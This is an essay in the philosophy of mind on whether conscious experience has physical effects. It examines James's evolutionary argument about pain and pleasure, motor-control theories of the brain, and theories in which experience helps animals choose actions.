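Interactionists believe that experiences have physical effects, but this leaves open which effects each experience has. Suppose that pleasure made animals withdraw and pain made them approach. Selection would then favour animals that felt pleasure when something burned them, because they would pull away, and they would survive as well as we do. Selection can only ensure that burns produce whichever feeling makes animals withdraw. To explain why that feeling is pain, interactionists have to assume a law by which pain causes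 withdrawal, and nothing else in their view makes this law more likely than the opposite one.

Physicalists have the same difficulty. If pain is a brain state, it has effects, but physicalism by itself does not specify which brain state is pain. Robinson agrees with Corabi about this and remarks that physicalism is compatible with arsenic tasting delicious.

A physicalist may answer that if unpleasantness is identical to some neural property, it could not have been anything else. But we still could not have predicted the match before discovering that identity. Mørch compares this answer to the claim that everything happens by necessity, which, even if true, would not help us predict or explain any particular event. Physicalists can also say that identities need no explanation. That seems reasonable for Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, but Robinson thinks the identity of a feeling with a neural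 property is puzzling in a way that ordinary identities are not.

Some functionalists avoid the problem by saying that "pain" means a state that makes creatures avoid harm. If they are right, it is hardly surprising that harmful things hurt. But then James's question should not have puzzled us. His argument is therefore not a good reason to become a functionalist of this kind, though anyone who already is one can ignore it.

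Corabi and Robinson disagree about how to describe the evidence. According to Robinson, Corabi wants to use exact correlations, such as the precise feeling and movement that result from a particular kind of cut. Robinson replies that neither physicalism nor interactionism predicts such details. Once a feeling is bad enough to make an animal avoid a danger, selection is unlikely to adjust it further. Robinson seems right that James's argument needs only the general match, but this doesn't answer Corabi's main criticism of it.

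### An example with numbers

As a simplified example of the criticism, suppose stimuli are beneficial, neutral or harmful, feelings are pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and each class of stimulus produces a different kind of feeling. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible pairings. The last column of the table shows what unpleasant feelings would have to make animals do for the animals to survive, if feelings drive behaviour.

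| Feeling from beneficial things | Feeling from neutral things | Feeling from harmful things | What unpleasant feelings must cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant | Avoidance |
| Neutral | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Avoidance |
| Pleasant | Unpleasant | Neutral | Indifference |
| Neutral | Unpleasant | Pleasant | Indifference |
| Unpleasant | Pleasant | Neutral | Approach |
| Unpleasant | Neutral | Pleasant | Approach |

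The top row shows the actual pairing. If epiphenomenalism is true and we have no idea which feelings go with which brain states, we might give each row a probability of 1/6.

Now suppose that feelings do have effects, but we don't know which. There are six ways to assign approach, indifference and avoidance to the three kinds of feeling. In each case, selection leaves only the pairing in which harmful things produce the feeling that causes avoidance and beneficial things produce the feeling that causes approach. Only one of the six assignments leads to the actual pairing. If they are all equally probable, the probability of the actual pairing is

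1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6.

This is the same as before, so the match gives us no reason to think that feelings have effects.

The result changes if unpleasant feelings must cause avoidance, and pleasant feelings must cause approach, because of how they feel. The probability of the actual pairing is then close to 1, and observing it multiplies the odds in favour of this view by about six. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 should change them to 6 to 10, which raises the probability of the view from about 9 per cent to about 38 per cent.

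An epiphenomenalist could also raise the probability to 1 by assuming that unpleasant feelings always accompany the brain activity that causes avoidance, and pleasant feelings the activity that causes approach. But this is only one of six possible versions of epiphenomenalism. If all six started out equally probable, this one had only a sixth of epiphenomenalism's initial probability, which cancels the advantage.

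The equal weights are only an illustration, and there are good reasons to question them. Feelings might vary smoothly with brain activity, from strong approach at one end to strong avoidance at the other. Neutral feelings would then stay in the middle, leaving only the actual pairing and its mirror image. The probability of the match would be 1/2, and observing it would only double the odds that feelings must have the effects they do. But if each of ten stimuli could independently have had any of the three feelings, the probability of all ten matching would be 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. That probability is too low if many of the stimuli act through the same brain systems. It may also be a mistake to assign probabilities to possible laws of nature at all.

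Corabi's criticism does not depend on these numbers. The view that experience has effects gains no advantage unless "pain causes avoidance" is more likely than "pain accompanies whatever causes avoidance". A defender of James's argument has to explain why it would be.

### Pain that repels because of how it feels

Mørch accepts that the argument fails to support ordinary physicalism or interactionism. She thinks it supports a more specific claim, the phenomenal powers view. On this view, pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad, and pleasure makes them pursue it because it feels good. The view needs no separate law to connect the feeling with its effect. People sometimes put up with pain, for example when cleaning a wound, but only because they have another motive.

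Mørch imagines a woman called Maya who was born unable to feel pain and has never learned that people avoid it. Doctors cure her, and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience, without watching how people behave when they are hurt, that pain will always make people try to avoid it unless something else motivates them. If the feeling itself produces the behaviour, Mørch finds it almost impossible to conceive of pain making someone seek more of it.

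If this is right, a single principle covers both pain and pleasure, and there is no further puzzle about why pain has the effects it does. Ordinary dualists and physicalists have to assume each connection between a feeling and its effects separately, and then explain why it holds.

One objection is that evolution or habit may have made us associate pain with avoidance so strongly that we cannot imagine pain leading to anything else. Mørch replies that we can imagine exceptions to other strong expectations. For example, we expect objects to affect each other only by contact, but can imagine them acting at a distance. We can also imagine pain leading to something other than avoidance if we suppose that an outside law determines its effects. A strong psychological association should have prevented us from imagining that too.

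A more serious problem is that when Maya steps on the nail, she presumably feels not only pain but also an urge to pull her foot away. She could learn from this urge what pain makes people do, without seeing that the pain's badness produces the urge. To separate the badness from the urge, we would need a case in which someone feels the full badness of pain but has no urge to avoid it.

Pain asymbolia does not help us decide between Mørch's view and functionalism. People with this condition say that they feel pain but it does not bother them. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who thinks they have the sensory part of pain without its unpleasantness. The condition is then compatible with her view, because the urge to avoid the pain disappears along with the unpleasantness. But a functionalist would also expect the two to disappear together.

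The view also has to fit with physics. Mørch doubts that physicalists can accept it, because physical qualities do not seem to reveal their effects in this way. For example, nobody could tell from the feel of a heavy object how fast it would fall. Interactionists could accept the view, but they would still have to reject causal closure or explain why actions have two sufficient causes. Mørch suggests combining it with Russellian monism, but she would also have to solve that theory's problem of how particles combine to make a pain.

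Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, also defends James but finds Mørch's account unsatisfactory unless we add that the self has causal powers. This makes some sense, since people, not feelings, try to avoid pain. But Wright then has to explain what the self is and how its powers fit with what the brain does. If the self is just the working brain, he must say what its powers add to the brain's ordinary ones. If it is something else, causal closure is again a problem.

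### Luck or design?

Some philosophers call the fit between experience and behaviour "psychophysical harmony" and argue that God is the best explanation for it. Mørch discusses a similar idea, "hedonic fine-tuning", named by analogy with the argument that God set the constants of physics so that life could exist. The laws linking brains to feelings could have made food disgusting to people who still kept eating it. It seems lucky that the laws did not do this, and a benevolent God would have had a reason to prevent it.

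An improbable result does not by itself show that someone planned it. If a person wins the lottery ten times in a row, we suspect cheating because we know that people want to win and sometimes cheat. Mørch thinks that if we could rule out cheating, we should put the wins down to chance, because no impersonal process would favour those numbers. She sets theism aside for other reasons, including the existence of evil, and looks for an impersonal process that would favour the match between feelings and behaviour.

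Theism would be an odd way to save James's argument. God could have chosen laws under which pain accompanies avoidance without causing it, and our feelings would fit our behaviour just as well. A theist therefore has less reason than an atheist to reject epiphenomenalism because of that fit. James himself admitted that a rational harmony built into the world would explain the facts, but he thought his scientific opponents would never accept one.

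The match is also worse than we might expect from a benevolent designer. The pain of an incurable disease can last for months, even though the patient can do nothing useful in response. Such pain has little effect on how many children people have, so natural selection could easily have left it in place, but a theist has to find some other reason for it.

Some people explain why the constants of physics allow life, without appealing to God, by supposing that there are many universes and that we could only find ourselves in one that allows life. Mørch argues that this reasoning cannot explain why our feelings fit our behaviour, because conscious people could also find themselves in a universe where food tasted disgusting and they ate it anyway.

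### A physicist's difficulty

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent takes James's argument as a reason to look for new physics. He finds it implausible that experience should seem so well designed to motivate useful behaviour if it has no effect on the body. He gives a probability of 0.2 to the existence of undiscovered physical laws connected with consciousness. He acknowledges that known physics describes living things very well, so any new effects would have to be very subtle.

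Yet Kent admits he is still struggling even to sketch a model that would explain why consciousness seems so well adapted. Corabi's criticism suggests why this is hard. A new law that allowed experience to affect matter would not explain this apparent adaptation unless it also made unpleasant experiences cause avoidance. If Kent built that into the law, he would be assuming what he wanted to explain. Finding new physical effects in the brain would be strong evidence against epiphenomenalism, but it might still leave James's question unanswered.

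### From pain to reasoning

James's argument concerns pleasure and pain, and it is not obvious how to extend it to intelligent thought. For comparison, Mørch mentions what might be a similar coincidence in thinking, described by the philosopher Philip Goff. If each step in the cook's reasoning about when to leave for the shop feels like something, it seems fortunate that these experiences follow one another in a sensible order and fit what the cook then does. If they have no effects, the cook could have walked to the shop in the same way while experiencing thoughts about giraffes.

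Goff suggests that the explanation might be God, laws of nature that favour what is valuable, or a basic ability to respond to reasons. Mørch wonders whether her own view might work here too, but thinks the experience of thinking is too elusive for anyone to be sure. Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts have any feel of their own, apart from the words and images that accompany them. It is easy to believe that pain repels us because of how it feels, but much less clear that the feel of believing two premises makes anyone draw the conclusion.

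Natural selection can favour good reasoning only if that reasoning changes what an animal does. So the usefulness of reasoning does not by itself show that the experience of reasoning is useful.

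## Whether brains exist to control muscles

Someone who works out that the shop shuts in half an hour gains nothing from the thought unless they then walk there. Several neuroscientists have built a general theory of the brain on such observations, holding that brains evolved to control movement and that perception, memory and thought are useful only because they improve it. We might expect this theory to explain what experience is for, or to show that it has no function.

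### From whispers to felled trees

The physiologist Charles Sherrington observed that everything people do, "from a whisper in the forest to a felling of a tree", is movement. Greenfield (1996) quotes the line in *Exploring the Brain* and adds that someone whose muscles had all stopped working could only drool or cry. In 1952 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry went further, writing that "the sole product of brain function is motor coordination" (quoted in *Autism as a developmental disorder in intentional movement and affective engagement*). He thought that perceiving an object means being prepared to respond to it. According to *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions*, he was complaining that his colleagues studied mental activities without relating them to movement.

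In *I of the Vortex* (2002), the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás gave the idea an evolutionary form. He argues that moving is dangerous for an animal that cannot anticipate what will happen next, so prediction is the brain's most basic function. He describes the mind as movement that has become internal. Daniel Wolpert, who studies how people control movement, popularized the theory with a 2011 talk, *The real reason for brains*. In an earlier lecture, reported in The Kavli Foundation's *Smart Moves* (2010), he said that we have a brain "for one reason and one reason only", to produce adaptable and complex movements.

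Their shared argument comes to this:

1. An animal affects the world almost only by moving.
2. Natural selection can favour a brain process only for its effects on survival and reproduction.
3. Therefore, selection favoured perception, memory and thought for what they add to movement.

The word "almost" allows for tears, sweat and other products of glands. As an example, Wolpert says in the University of Cambridge's *The man with the golden brain* that remembering childhood or seeing the colour of a rose has no evolutionary advantage if it never affects how a person later moves. The human brain also uses nine times as much energy as the average organ, according to Mars (2026) in *The Fox, the Shrew, and You*, so we would expect natural selection to remove brain tissue that never improved behaviour.

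This argument supports a modest conclusion, that thinking is useful only if it eventually changes what the muscles do. Wolpert draws a stronger one, that the brain exists to control movement. The second does not follow from the first. A printed newspaper's reports reach readers only through a printing press, but the newspaper does not exist to run the press, and most of its work goes into finding things out. To support Wolpert's conclusion, we would need to know how much of the brain's work goes into controlling movement.

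### Why moving well is hard

Controlling muscles is probably harder than most people think. Franklin and Wolpert (2011), in *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control*, describe the problems an ice-hockey goalkeeper's brain has to solve when an opponent shoots. A human body has around 600 muscles acting on more than 200 joints, so the brain has to choose among infinitely many ways to get a glove to the puck. The force a muscle produces depends on its length and on how fast that length is changing, as well as on the command it receives, so the effect of two commands together is not simply the sum of their separate effects. Muscles also tire during a game, and over the years limbs grow and muscles weaken, so a command that worked before may stop working.

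Nerve signals are noisy, so the same command never produces quite the same movement twice, and stronger commands produce more noise. When someone reaches for a ball, some paths therefore leave the hand's final position more uncertain than others. According to The Kavli Foundation, people's actual movements match those predicted by a model that minimizes this uncertainty.

The brain's information is also out of date. Signals from the senses typically arrive about 100 milliseconds late, and in that time a puck travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres. A command from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends instructions to the muscles, then takes about 40 milliseconds to produce any force in the arm. Some eye movements are over before any feedback about them reaches the brain.

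Playing chess feels harder than picking up a chess piece, but that feeling is a poor guide to how much the brain has to compute for each. Wolpert pointed out in 2010 that computers could already sometimes beat the best chess players, while no machine was as dexterous as a five-year-old child.

### Combining prediction with the senses

One way to deal with delays is to predict. A forward model is a system, in a brain or a machine, that predicts how a body will respond to a command and what the senses should detect as a result. When the cook reaches for a cup, a forward model can combine the hand's last known position with the command to the arm to estimate where the hand is now, before the brain has processed what the eyes see. Small errors accumulate, as they do when walkers estimate their position by counting steps, so the brain has to keep correcting its predictions with information from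 the senses, which also contains errors.

The best way to combine the two depends on how reliable each is. A standard measure of unreliability is the variance, which is the average squared error of an unbiased estimate. Let p be the predicted position, with variance V<sub>p</sub>, and s the position that the senses indicate, with variance V<sub>s</sub>. If their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average is

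estimate = w × p + (1 − w) × s, where w = (1/V<sub>p</sub>) / (1/V<sub>p</sub> + 1/V<sub>s</sub>).

Suppose the cook's forward model predicts that the hand is 10 centimetres from the cup, with a variance of 4, and the visual estimate is 15 centimetres, with a variance of 1. The prediction gets a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the visual estimate gets the remaining 0.8. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14 centimetres. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so it is more reliable than either source alone. If darkness in the kitchen raised the visual variance to 16, the weights would swap and the combined estimate would be 11 centimetres. A procedure called the Kalman filter repeats this calculation from moment to moment, starting each new prediction from the latest estimate.

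People seem to do something similar. Franklin and Wolpert describe a 2004 experiment in which people reached for a target while a display showed their hand slightly to one side of its real position. The size of the shift varied around an average, which people could learn with practice, and the experimenters sometimes blurred the display. People combined what they saw with what they had learned about the usual shift, in the way that is mathematically best. In a 2007 experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, just before people had to redirect a slow arm movement towards a target. Their reaching errors were what one would expect if their brains had planned the new movement from a hand position 140 milliseconds out of date. This suggests that the cerebellum normally helps to predict where the hand is.

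Both experiments support the view that the brain predicts the results of its own commands. They reveal less about how it does so, and Franklin and Wolpert admit that little is known about how neurons carry out these computations.

### Why shoving matches escalate

Prediction also affects how things feel. When Wolpert's two daughters fought in the back of the car, each insisted that the other had hit harder. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003), which Wolpert co-authored, tested whether both children might be reporting honestly.

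Six pairs of people took turns to press on each other's left index finger for three seconds through a device that measured the force. The experimenters told each person to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed. Neither knew what the other's instructions were. A motor started the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The force then grew by an average of 38 per cent on each turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to about fourteen times the starting force, and it rose significantly in every pair. (The University of Cambridge article gives 70 per cent a turn, but at that rate eight turns would have taken the force above 17 newtons.)

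To find out why, the researchers tested 12 more people one at a time. A motor pressed on each person's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the person then had to reproduce that force on the same finger. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they used their other index finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor.

Shergill and colleagues conclude that when people press on their own finger, the brain predicts the resulting pressure and subtracts part of it, so the push feels about half as strong as the same push from outside. Moving a joystick is an unfamiliar way to press on a finger, so the brain makes no such prediction. The same subtraction may explain why people can't tickle themselves. It is useful because it makes touches from other sources stand out, and the escalating shoves are a by-product.

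People may have pushed harder because their own pushes felt weak, or the subtraction may have weakened the feeling and strengthened the push separately. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the joystick changed both the brain's processing and the feeling.

### The sea squirt's second brain

Supporters of the muscle-control theory often illustrate it with the sea squirt, a small marine animal that filters its food from the water. In Wolpert's version of the story, the young sea squirt swims about looking for a suitable rock, settles there for life and then eats its brain, which it no longer needs. According to Llinás, the larva looks like a tadpole and usually swims for a day or less. It has a balance organ, a patch of light-sensitive skin and a brain-like cluster of about 300 cells. After attaching itself head first to a surface, it absorbs its tail and most of its brain. Llinás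 concludes that only animals that actively move develop nervous systems.

The account of the larva is broadly right. Most of its brain cells degenerate, although Mars notes that probably only 177 of them were neurons. But the adult also has a kind of brain, very different from the larva's. It controls the muscles that draw water in through one tube and push it out through another, and the animal takes in more water when there is little food in it.

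A sea squirt therefore still needs a brain after it stops travelling. Llinás recognises that the adult needs some nerves for filtering but doesn't count them as a true nervous system, which exaggerates the contrast between larva and adult. The life cycle counts against the idea that brains are only for getting from place to place, though it fits the idea that brains control muscles. Mars thinks it better fits his own theory that brains evolved for foraging, the search for nutrients scattered across space and time, since both of the sea squirt's brains help it get food. But the sea squirt uses its muscles to feed, so we can't tell from this example whether the muscles or the food matter more.

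Even during its short swim, the larva does more than move its tail. It has about 30 sensory neurons in the organ it uses to smell and feel its surroundings, according to Science Connected Magazine's *Multitasking Sensory Neurons in the Brain of a Marine Invertebrate*, and it responds to the texture of a surface and to many different chemicals. Some chemicals that marine animals produce to defend themselves make it much less likely to settle. A larva that settled in the wrong place would probably not survive for long, however well it swam.

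### An animal that moves without nerves

*Trichoplax adhaerens* is a flat sea creature with no neurons or muscles. It is a few millimetres across and about a fiftieth of a millimetre thick. It glides over surfaces, changes direction abruptly, clamps itself over patches of algae to digest them, and reproduces by tearing itself in two.

Quanta Magazine's *This Animal's Behavior Is Mechanically Programmed* describes how the animal moves, which the biophysicists Manu Prakash and Matthew Storm Bull worked out. Thousands of tiny hairs called cilia cover its underside. Each one sweeps round, sticks briefly to the surface and pops off again, like a leg taking a step. This slightly raises or lowers the tissue around it, which tugs on neighbouring cells and changes how their cilia move. The tugs spread quickly enough to turn large numbers of cilia in the same direction within seconds, without any part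 of the animal directing the rest.

An animal can therefore move in a coordinated way, and find food, without a nervous system. Nervous systems may still have evolved to control movement, but the need to move isn't enough to explain them. The explanation has to involve something that cilia and tugging cells do badly, such as moving a large body quickly. It also has to cover why some animals have brains, since others hunt with only a network of nerves, as BrainFacts' *No-Brainer, Part 1* points out.

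Nervous systems may also have originated more than once. Comb jellies, predators that swim by beating rows of cilia, have both nerves and muscles. Nautilus' *Evolution May Be Drunk, But It's Serious About Making Brains* (2014) describes a study in which the neurobiologist Leonid Moroz and his colleagues compared genetic sequences from 11 species and concluded that the comb jellies' ancestors split off from those of all other animals before sponges did. If so, either the common ancestor of all animals had a nervous system and sponges, which have no nerves, lost theirs without trace, or comb jellies evolved one separately.

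Moroz favours separate evolution because comb jellies lack most of the genes and proteins that other animals use to build and run their nervous systems. For example, they seem to have no serotonin or dopamine, and a gene active in the nerves of all other animals is active in comb jellies only outside the nerves. But some biologists doubted the proposed family tree, and the evidence from sponges is hard to interpret. *Elements of a nervous system in sponges* considers whether the relevant molecules in sponges are the beginnings of a nervous system, the remains of one, or parts of a system that does something else.

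If nerves did evolve twice, they may have evolved for a different reason each time. The biologist Andreas Hejnol suggests that long cells that pass chemical signals to one another are a good solution for any animal that needs fast communication. Movement is only one of the reasons an animal might need it.

### Keeping a body alive and in step

The neuroscientist Peter Sterling and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that the brain's main task is to regulate the inside of the body, partly by anticipating what the body will need. For example, blood pressure has to adjust as someone gets out of bed, or they may faint. On this view, movement is one way an animal keeps itself supplied with water, salt, oxygen and energy.

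The argument for muscle control leaves out the brain's role in regulating the body. It starts from how an animal affects the world, but selection acts on everything that affects survival, including what happens inside the animal. A brain that released the wrong hormones could kill the animal without moving a limb. Defenders of the muscle-control theory can reply that the heart is a muscle and that muscles in the artery walls help to control blood pressure. This is true, but it extends "movement" well beyond actions like playing tennis or moving chess pieces, and it still doesn't account for the brain's control of glands.

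In practice, moving and regulating the body are hard to separate. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* explains that larger and more complex bodies need more elaborate signalling. According to *From thought to action*, walking or running requires changes in breathing, heart rate, body temperature and blood pressure, some of them before the first step. Animals also move to get what their bodies need, so it may be a mistake to insist that either task came first.

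In *Moving and sensing without input and output* (2015), the philosopher Fred Keijzer questions a different assumption, that the first nervous systems linked the senses to the muscles so that an animal could respond to what it detected. If an early animal moved by contracting a sheet of muscle-like tissue, and parts of the sheet contracted at random, they would pull against one another and the animal would go nowhere. Keijzer proposes that early nervous systems solved this problem by coordinating the contractions, and that this coordination then made a new kind of sensing possible, because an animal that moves its whole surface in an organised way can sense the shape of whatever it touches.

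Keijzer, with the biologist Gáspár Jékely and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, has argued for treating these as separate jobs. A net of nerves that makes a swimming animal's whole body contract at once is useful even if it carries no information about the outside world. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Graham Brown cut the nerve pathways that carry sensation from animals' legs to the spinal cord. Llinás reports that the animals could still produce an organised walking pattern, which shows that the two jobs can be separated in living animals. The senses normally adjust this pattern, for instance when a foot slips, but do not generate it. Brown's animals had highly evolved spinal cords, so the experiment is not direct evidence about the first nervous systems, but it makes Keijzer's proposal easier to believe.

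His account is still an account of movement. It differs from Wolpert's and Llinás's mainly on whether early nervous systems predicted and responded to the world or simply coordinated the parts of the body.

### Complex brains and good eyes

The first nervous systems were presumably simple, so their origin may reveal little about why some animals later became intelligent. *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2024) compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages and found complex brains together with complex cognition in only three: vertebrates, the group of molluscs that includes octopuses, and the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs. The paper attributes this to a combination of traits that let these animals look around actively and use what they saw to guide skilled movement. Such animals could move quickly in three dimensions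 instead of creeping over a surface, and could act on their own initiative instead of mostly reacting.

This supports the idea that difficult movement and intelligence evolved together. But Coombs and Trestman emphasize sharp eyes and layered visual areas in the brain, which increased the amount of processing by several orders of magnitude. Much of the extra brainpower may therefore have gone into working out what the animal was seeing. Since the traits evolved together in only three lineages, comparing lineages can't easily show which trait drove the others.

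### Mathematics and locked-in syndrome

A trait can also acquire uses unrelated to its origin, as ostrich wings did. A mathematician can lie still and prove that there is no largest prime number. If there were one, the primes could all be listed, multiplied together and one added to the result. The new number would leave a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors would be missing from a supposedly complete list. This reasoning is correct because of a fact about numbers. The mathematician may later write it down, but similar hand movements could have written down a mistake.

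Being able to prove theorems about primes did not help our ancestors survive. Selection presumably favoured more general abilities, such as keeping track of quantities and following a chain of consequences, and people then found new uses for them. The brain's machinery for movement may also have gained new uses. *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction* (Wolpert, Doya and Kawato, 2003) describes parallels between controlling one's own body and understanding other people. A brain that can predict what its own arm will do already has some of what it needs to predict what someone else's will do. But if the same machinery now helps people to understand each other, controlling muscles is no longer its only function.

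People with locked-in syndrome can keep thinking with almost no movement. The usual cause is damage to the brainstem, often from a stroke, which cuts off the brain's commands to almost all the muscles. The person stays awake and can think, and can typically still move the eyes or eyelids. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* in this condition. He composed and memorised passages in his head, then dictated them by blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.

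Bauby's case fits the modest conclusion well, since without that eyelid nobody would have read the book. (Some paralysed people can now communicate through electrodes that record brain activity, so even this last muscle isn't always necessary.) His case fits the stronger conclusion badly, because he did nearly all the composing before he blinked. Someone who thinks thought is internalised movement can reply that Bauby learned to speak and write while he could still move, and that his brain may have gone on planning movements it could not carry out. He may well have rehearsed his sentences with the same parts of the brain he once used to speak them. But if every sequence of predictions in the brain counts as internal movement, including a proof about primes, we learn little about thinking from the claim that it is movement.

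### Control with or without feeling

Some people take the muscle-control theory to show that consciousness does nothing. Cranleigh School reports a talk in which a visiting professor argued that we have brains only for movement, and that conscious thought is therefore just a by-product. Sperry reached the opposite conclusion from much the same starting point. In 1980, he wrote that the view of consciousness he outlined in 1952 logically implied that conscious experience causally influences brain activity.

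Each of them must also assume either that experiences play a part in the brain processes that control movement or that they only accompany those processes. As with pain, selection for those processes doesn't show which assumption is right. Some theories tie experience specifically to the control of muscles, but they need separate evidence.

Llinás himself gives an example of control without awareness. People sometimes blink just before an insect reaches the eye, without consciously seeing it, so the brain must have predicted its arrival. The mathematics of prediction doesn't require awareness either. Engineers use the Kalman filter to track aircraft by combining predictions with radar signals. When the variances are 4 and 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, whether or not the system doing the calculation feels anything.

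## Whether experience helps an animal choose what to do

People don't experience most of the process that controls their movements. When someone reaches for a cup, they see the cup and feel their arm move, but they don't experience the commands that set how hard each muscle pulls. This is puzzling if experience helps people control their bodies.

### Posting a card through a slot

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged parts of the brain that a woman known as D.F. needed to recognise shapes. She could still see colours and surface textures, but she could not tell a square from an oblong. In 1991 the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner and their colleagues reported testing her with a slot that they could turn to any angle. She was often badly wrong when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot without reaching for it. But she could post the card through the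 slot almost as accurately as other people, and she started turning it the right way while her hand was still moving towards the slot.

Milner and Goodale explain this by distinguishing two visual pathways in the brain. One, which the poisoning had damaged, lets people recognise what they see. The other guides the hand, and they think people are never conscious of what it does.

Thomas Schenk objected in 2012 that D.F. usually touched the things she reached for, so she could have used touch to correct her movements. He used mirrors to show her an object in a place where there was nothing to touch, and her grip then matched the object's size no better than her judgements did. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues replied that closing your fingers on empty air is miming, which relies on the damaged pathway. In their own test, the object she touched was always the same size while the size she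 saw varied, and her grip still varied with the size she saw.

Even if the two-pathway account is right, D.F. may have experienced the slot's angle without being able to report or match it. She also knew what she was doing, since she understood the request and decided to post the card. And the unfelt information guiding her hand faded quickly. She could shape her grip to fit a block in front of her, but not if she had to wait two seconds after last seeing it, which other people manage easily.

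D.F.'s case therefore fits the idea that experience helps people choose what to do, while unconscious processes handle the details. It doesn't establish this, because D.F., like patients with blindsight, had lost access to information about shape as well as any experience of it.

Several theories give experience a role in choosing actions. Do they explain why that role requires experience, or only why it is useful for something to fill it?

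### Several drivers and one steering wheel

Morsella, Godwin and colleagues, in *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, imagine a simple mammal resting in a warm cave. It has been able to see the way out for hours but has had no reason to use it. Then it smells smoke and, a little reluctantly, leaves. Their "passive frame theory" explains its behaviour like this:

1. Separate systems in the brain produce urges without consulting one another. One inclines the animal to stay where it is warm, and another to get away from the smoke.
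2. All these systems compete for the skeletal muscles, which move the limbs and produce speech. These muscles can usually follow only one course at a time, like a car with several drivers and one steering wheel.
3. The urges appear together in experience, along with the sight of the exit, the warmth and the smell.
4. The unconscious systems that control the muscles respond to this whole collection at once. The smoke therefore changes how the animal responds to an exit that it could already see.

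Experience only provides the common frame in steps 3 and 4. It doesn't weigh the urges or choose between them. It also doesn't store memories or draw conclusions. Unconscious systems do that, and the animal feels only the results. Morsella and colleagues even deny that one conscious thought can directly cause another.

If they are right, experience has physical effects but plays a smaller part in intelligent thought than most people suppose. On their view, a cook works out without the help of experience that it is time to leave for the shop. The conclusion then appears in experience, where it can compete with the wish to stay in a comfortable chair.

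The main evidence is that people feel some conflicts but not others. Swimmers who hold their breath under water feel both the urge to breathe in and the determination not to. Bright light narrows the pupil and strong emotion widens it, but nobody feels torn about how wide their pupils should be. Breathing uses skeletal muscle, whereas smooth muscle controls the pupil. Similarly, people can feel themselves chewing but not the muscular waves that move food along the gut.

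People also don't feel conflicts between their senses. When they watch a mouth form "ga" while the sound "ba" plays, many of them hear "da". They don't notice that what they saw didn't match what they heard, or that their brain had to resolve the conflict.

### Experiments on felt conflict

In the Stroop task, people have to name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. If the word "blue" is in red ink, reading the word and naming the colour lead to different answers. *Passive frame theory*, a reply by Morsella, Godwin and colleagues to their critics, reports that people feel a stronger urge to make a mistake in this condition than in others. If "blue" is in blue ink, both processes lead to the same answer, and people may not notice that both took place. People also feel a conflict when they intend to point left and right at once, but they do not feel conflicts involving smooth muscle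 or conflicts between the senses.

These results support the claim that people feel conflicts over what to do with their skeletal muscles. They do not show that the feeling helps to resolve the conflict, because competition between two plans in the brain could cause both the feeling and the hesitation. The contrast with the pupil may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the brain never makes information about the pupil available for report or planning. People would then lack access to the conflict whether or not experience has any effect.

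In a published commentary on the theory, Ayars describes an experiment in which researchers flash an arrow too briefly for people to see and then show a visible arrow that indicates which way to respond. The hidden arrow affects the response in a way that suggests the brain first prepared one movement and then inhibited it. If so, the brain can settle some conflicts over skeletal muscles without awareness. Morsella and colleagues answer that their theory concerns stronger conflicts, in which each plan would have produced an action by itself. They add that people may feel an urge without seeing the arrow that caused it. Their reply is reasonable, and a person who resolved a conflict between two plans of that strength without feeling either would be evidence against the theory.

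Bernhard Hommel and Reinout Wiers question whether conscious experience develops fast enough to help someone choose. People typically respond in about 450 milliseconds in conflict tasks, and by some estimates a conscious state takes hundreds of milliseconds to develop. Hommel and Wiers suggest that feeling a conflict might be more useful afterwards. A smoker who notices a craving, for example, can ask friends for help in resisting the next one. Morsella and colleagues think experience works fast enough to influence ordinary voluntary actions, but they don't offer a measurement that would settle the question.

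### A stable world for a moving animal

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker starts from a problem that every moving animal has. When an animal turns its head, the image of its surroundings slides across its eyes, much as it would if the surroundings had moved. People's eyes jump several times a second, yet the room they are looking at seems to stay still. If someone gently presses the side of one eye with a finger, the room does seem to move, because the brain has not sent a command to the eye muscles and so doesn't make its usual correction.

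Merker proposes that the brain removes the effects of the animal's own movements and builds a stable model of the world with the body at its centre. The animal can then choose its next action based on where things are and what it needs. He thinks the contents of this model are what the animal experiences. In his commentary on passive frame theory, he suggests the cortex, the brain's outer layer, works with probabilities, and a structure beneath it settles on a single best estimate from moment to moment.

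His view fits what people experience. Another commentator, Bruce Bridgeman, points out that activity in the brain's visual areas shifts with every eye movement, yet the world we see stays still. We seem to experience a corrected version of the signal from the eyes.

Merker's evidence also includes children born without a cortex, who seem to feel comfort and distress, and cats whose cortex has been surgically removed, which can still find their way around by sight and touch (Newen and Montemayor, *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*). But Huxley concluded that his frogs were unconscious. Neither man could ask his subjects what they felt, so each had to rely on what he already believed about which parts of the brain produce experience.

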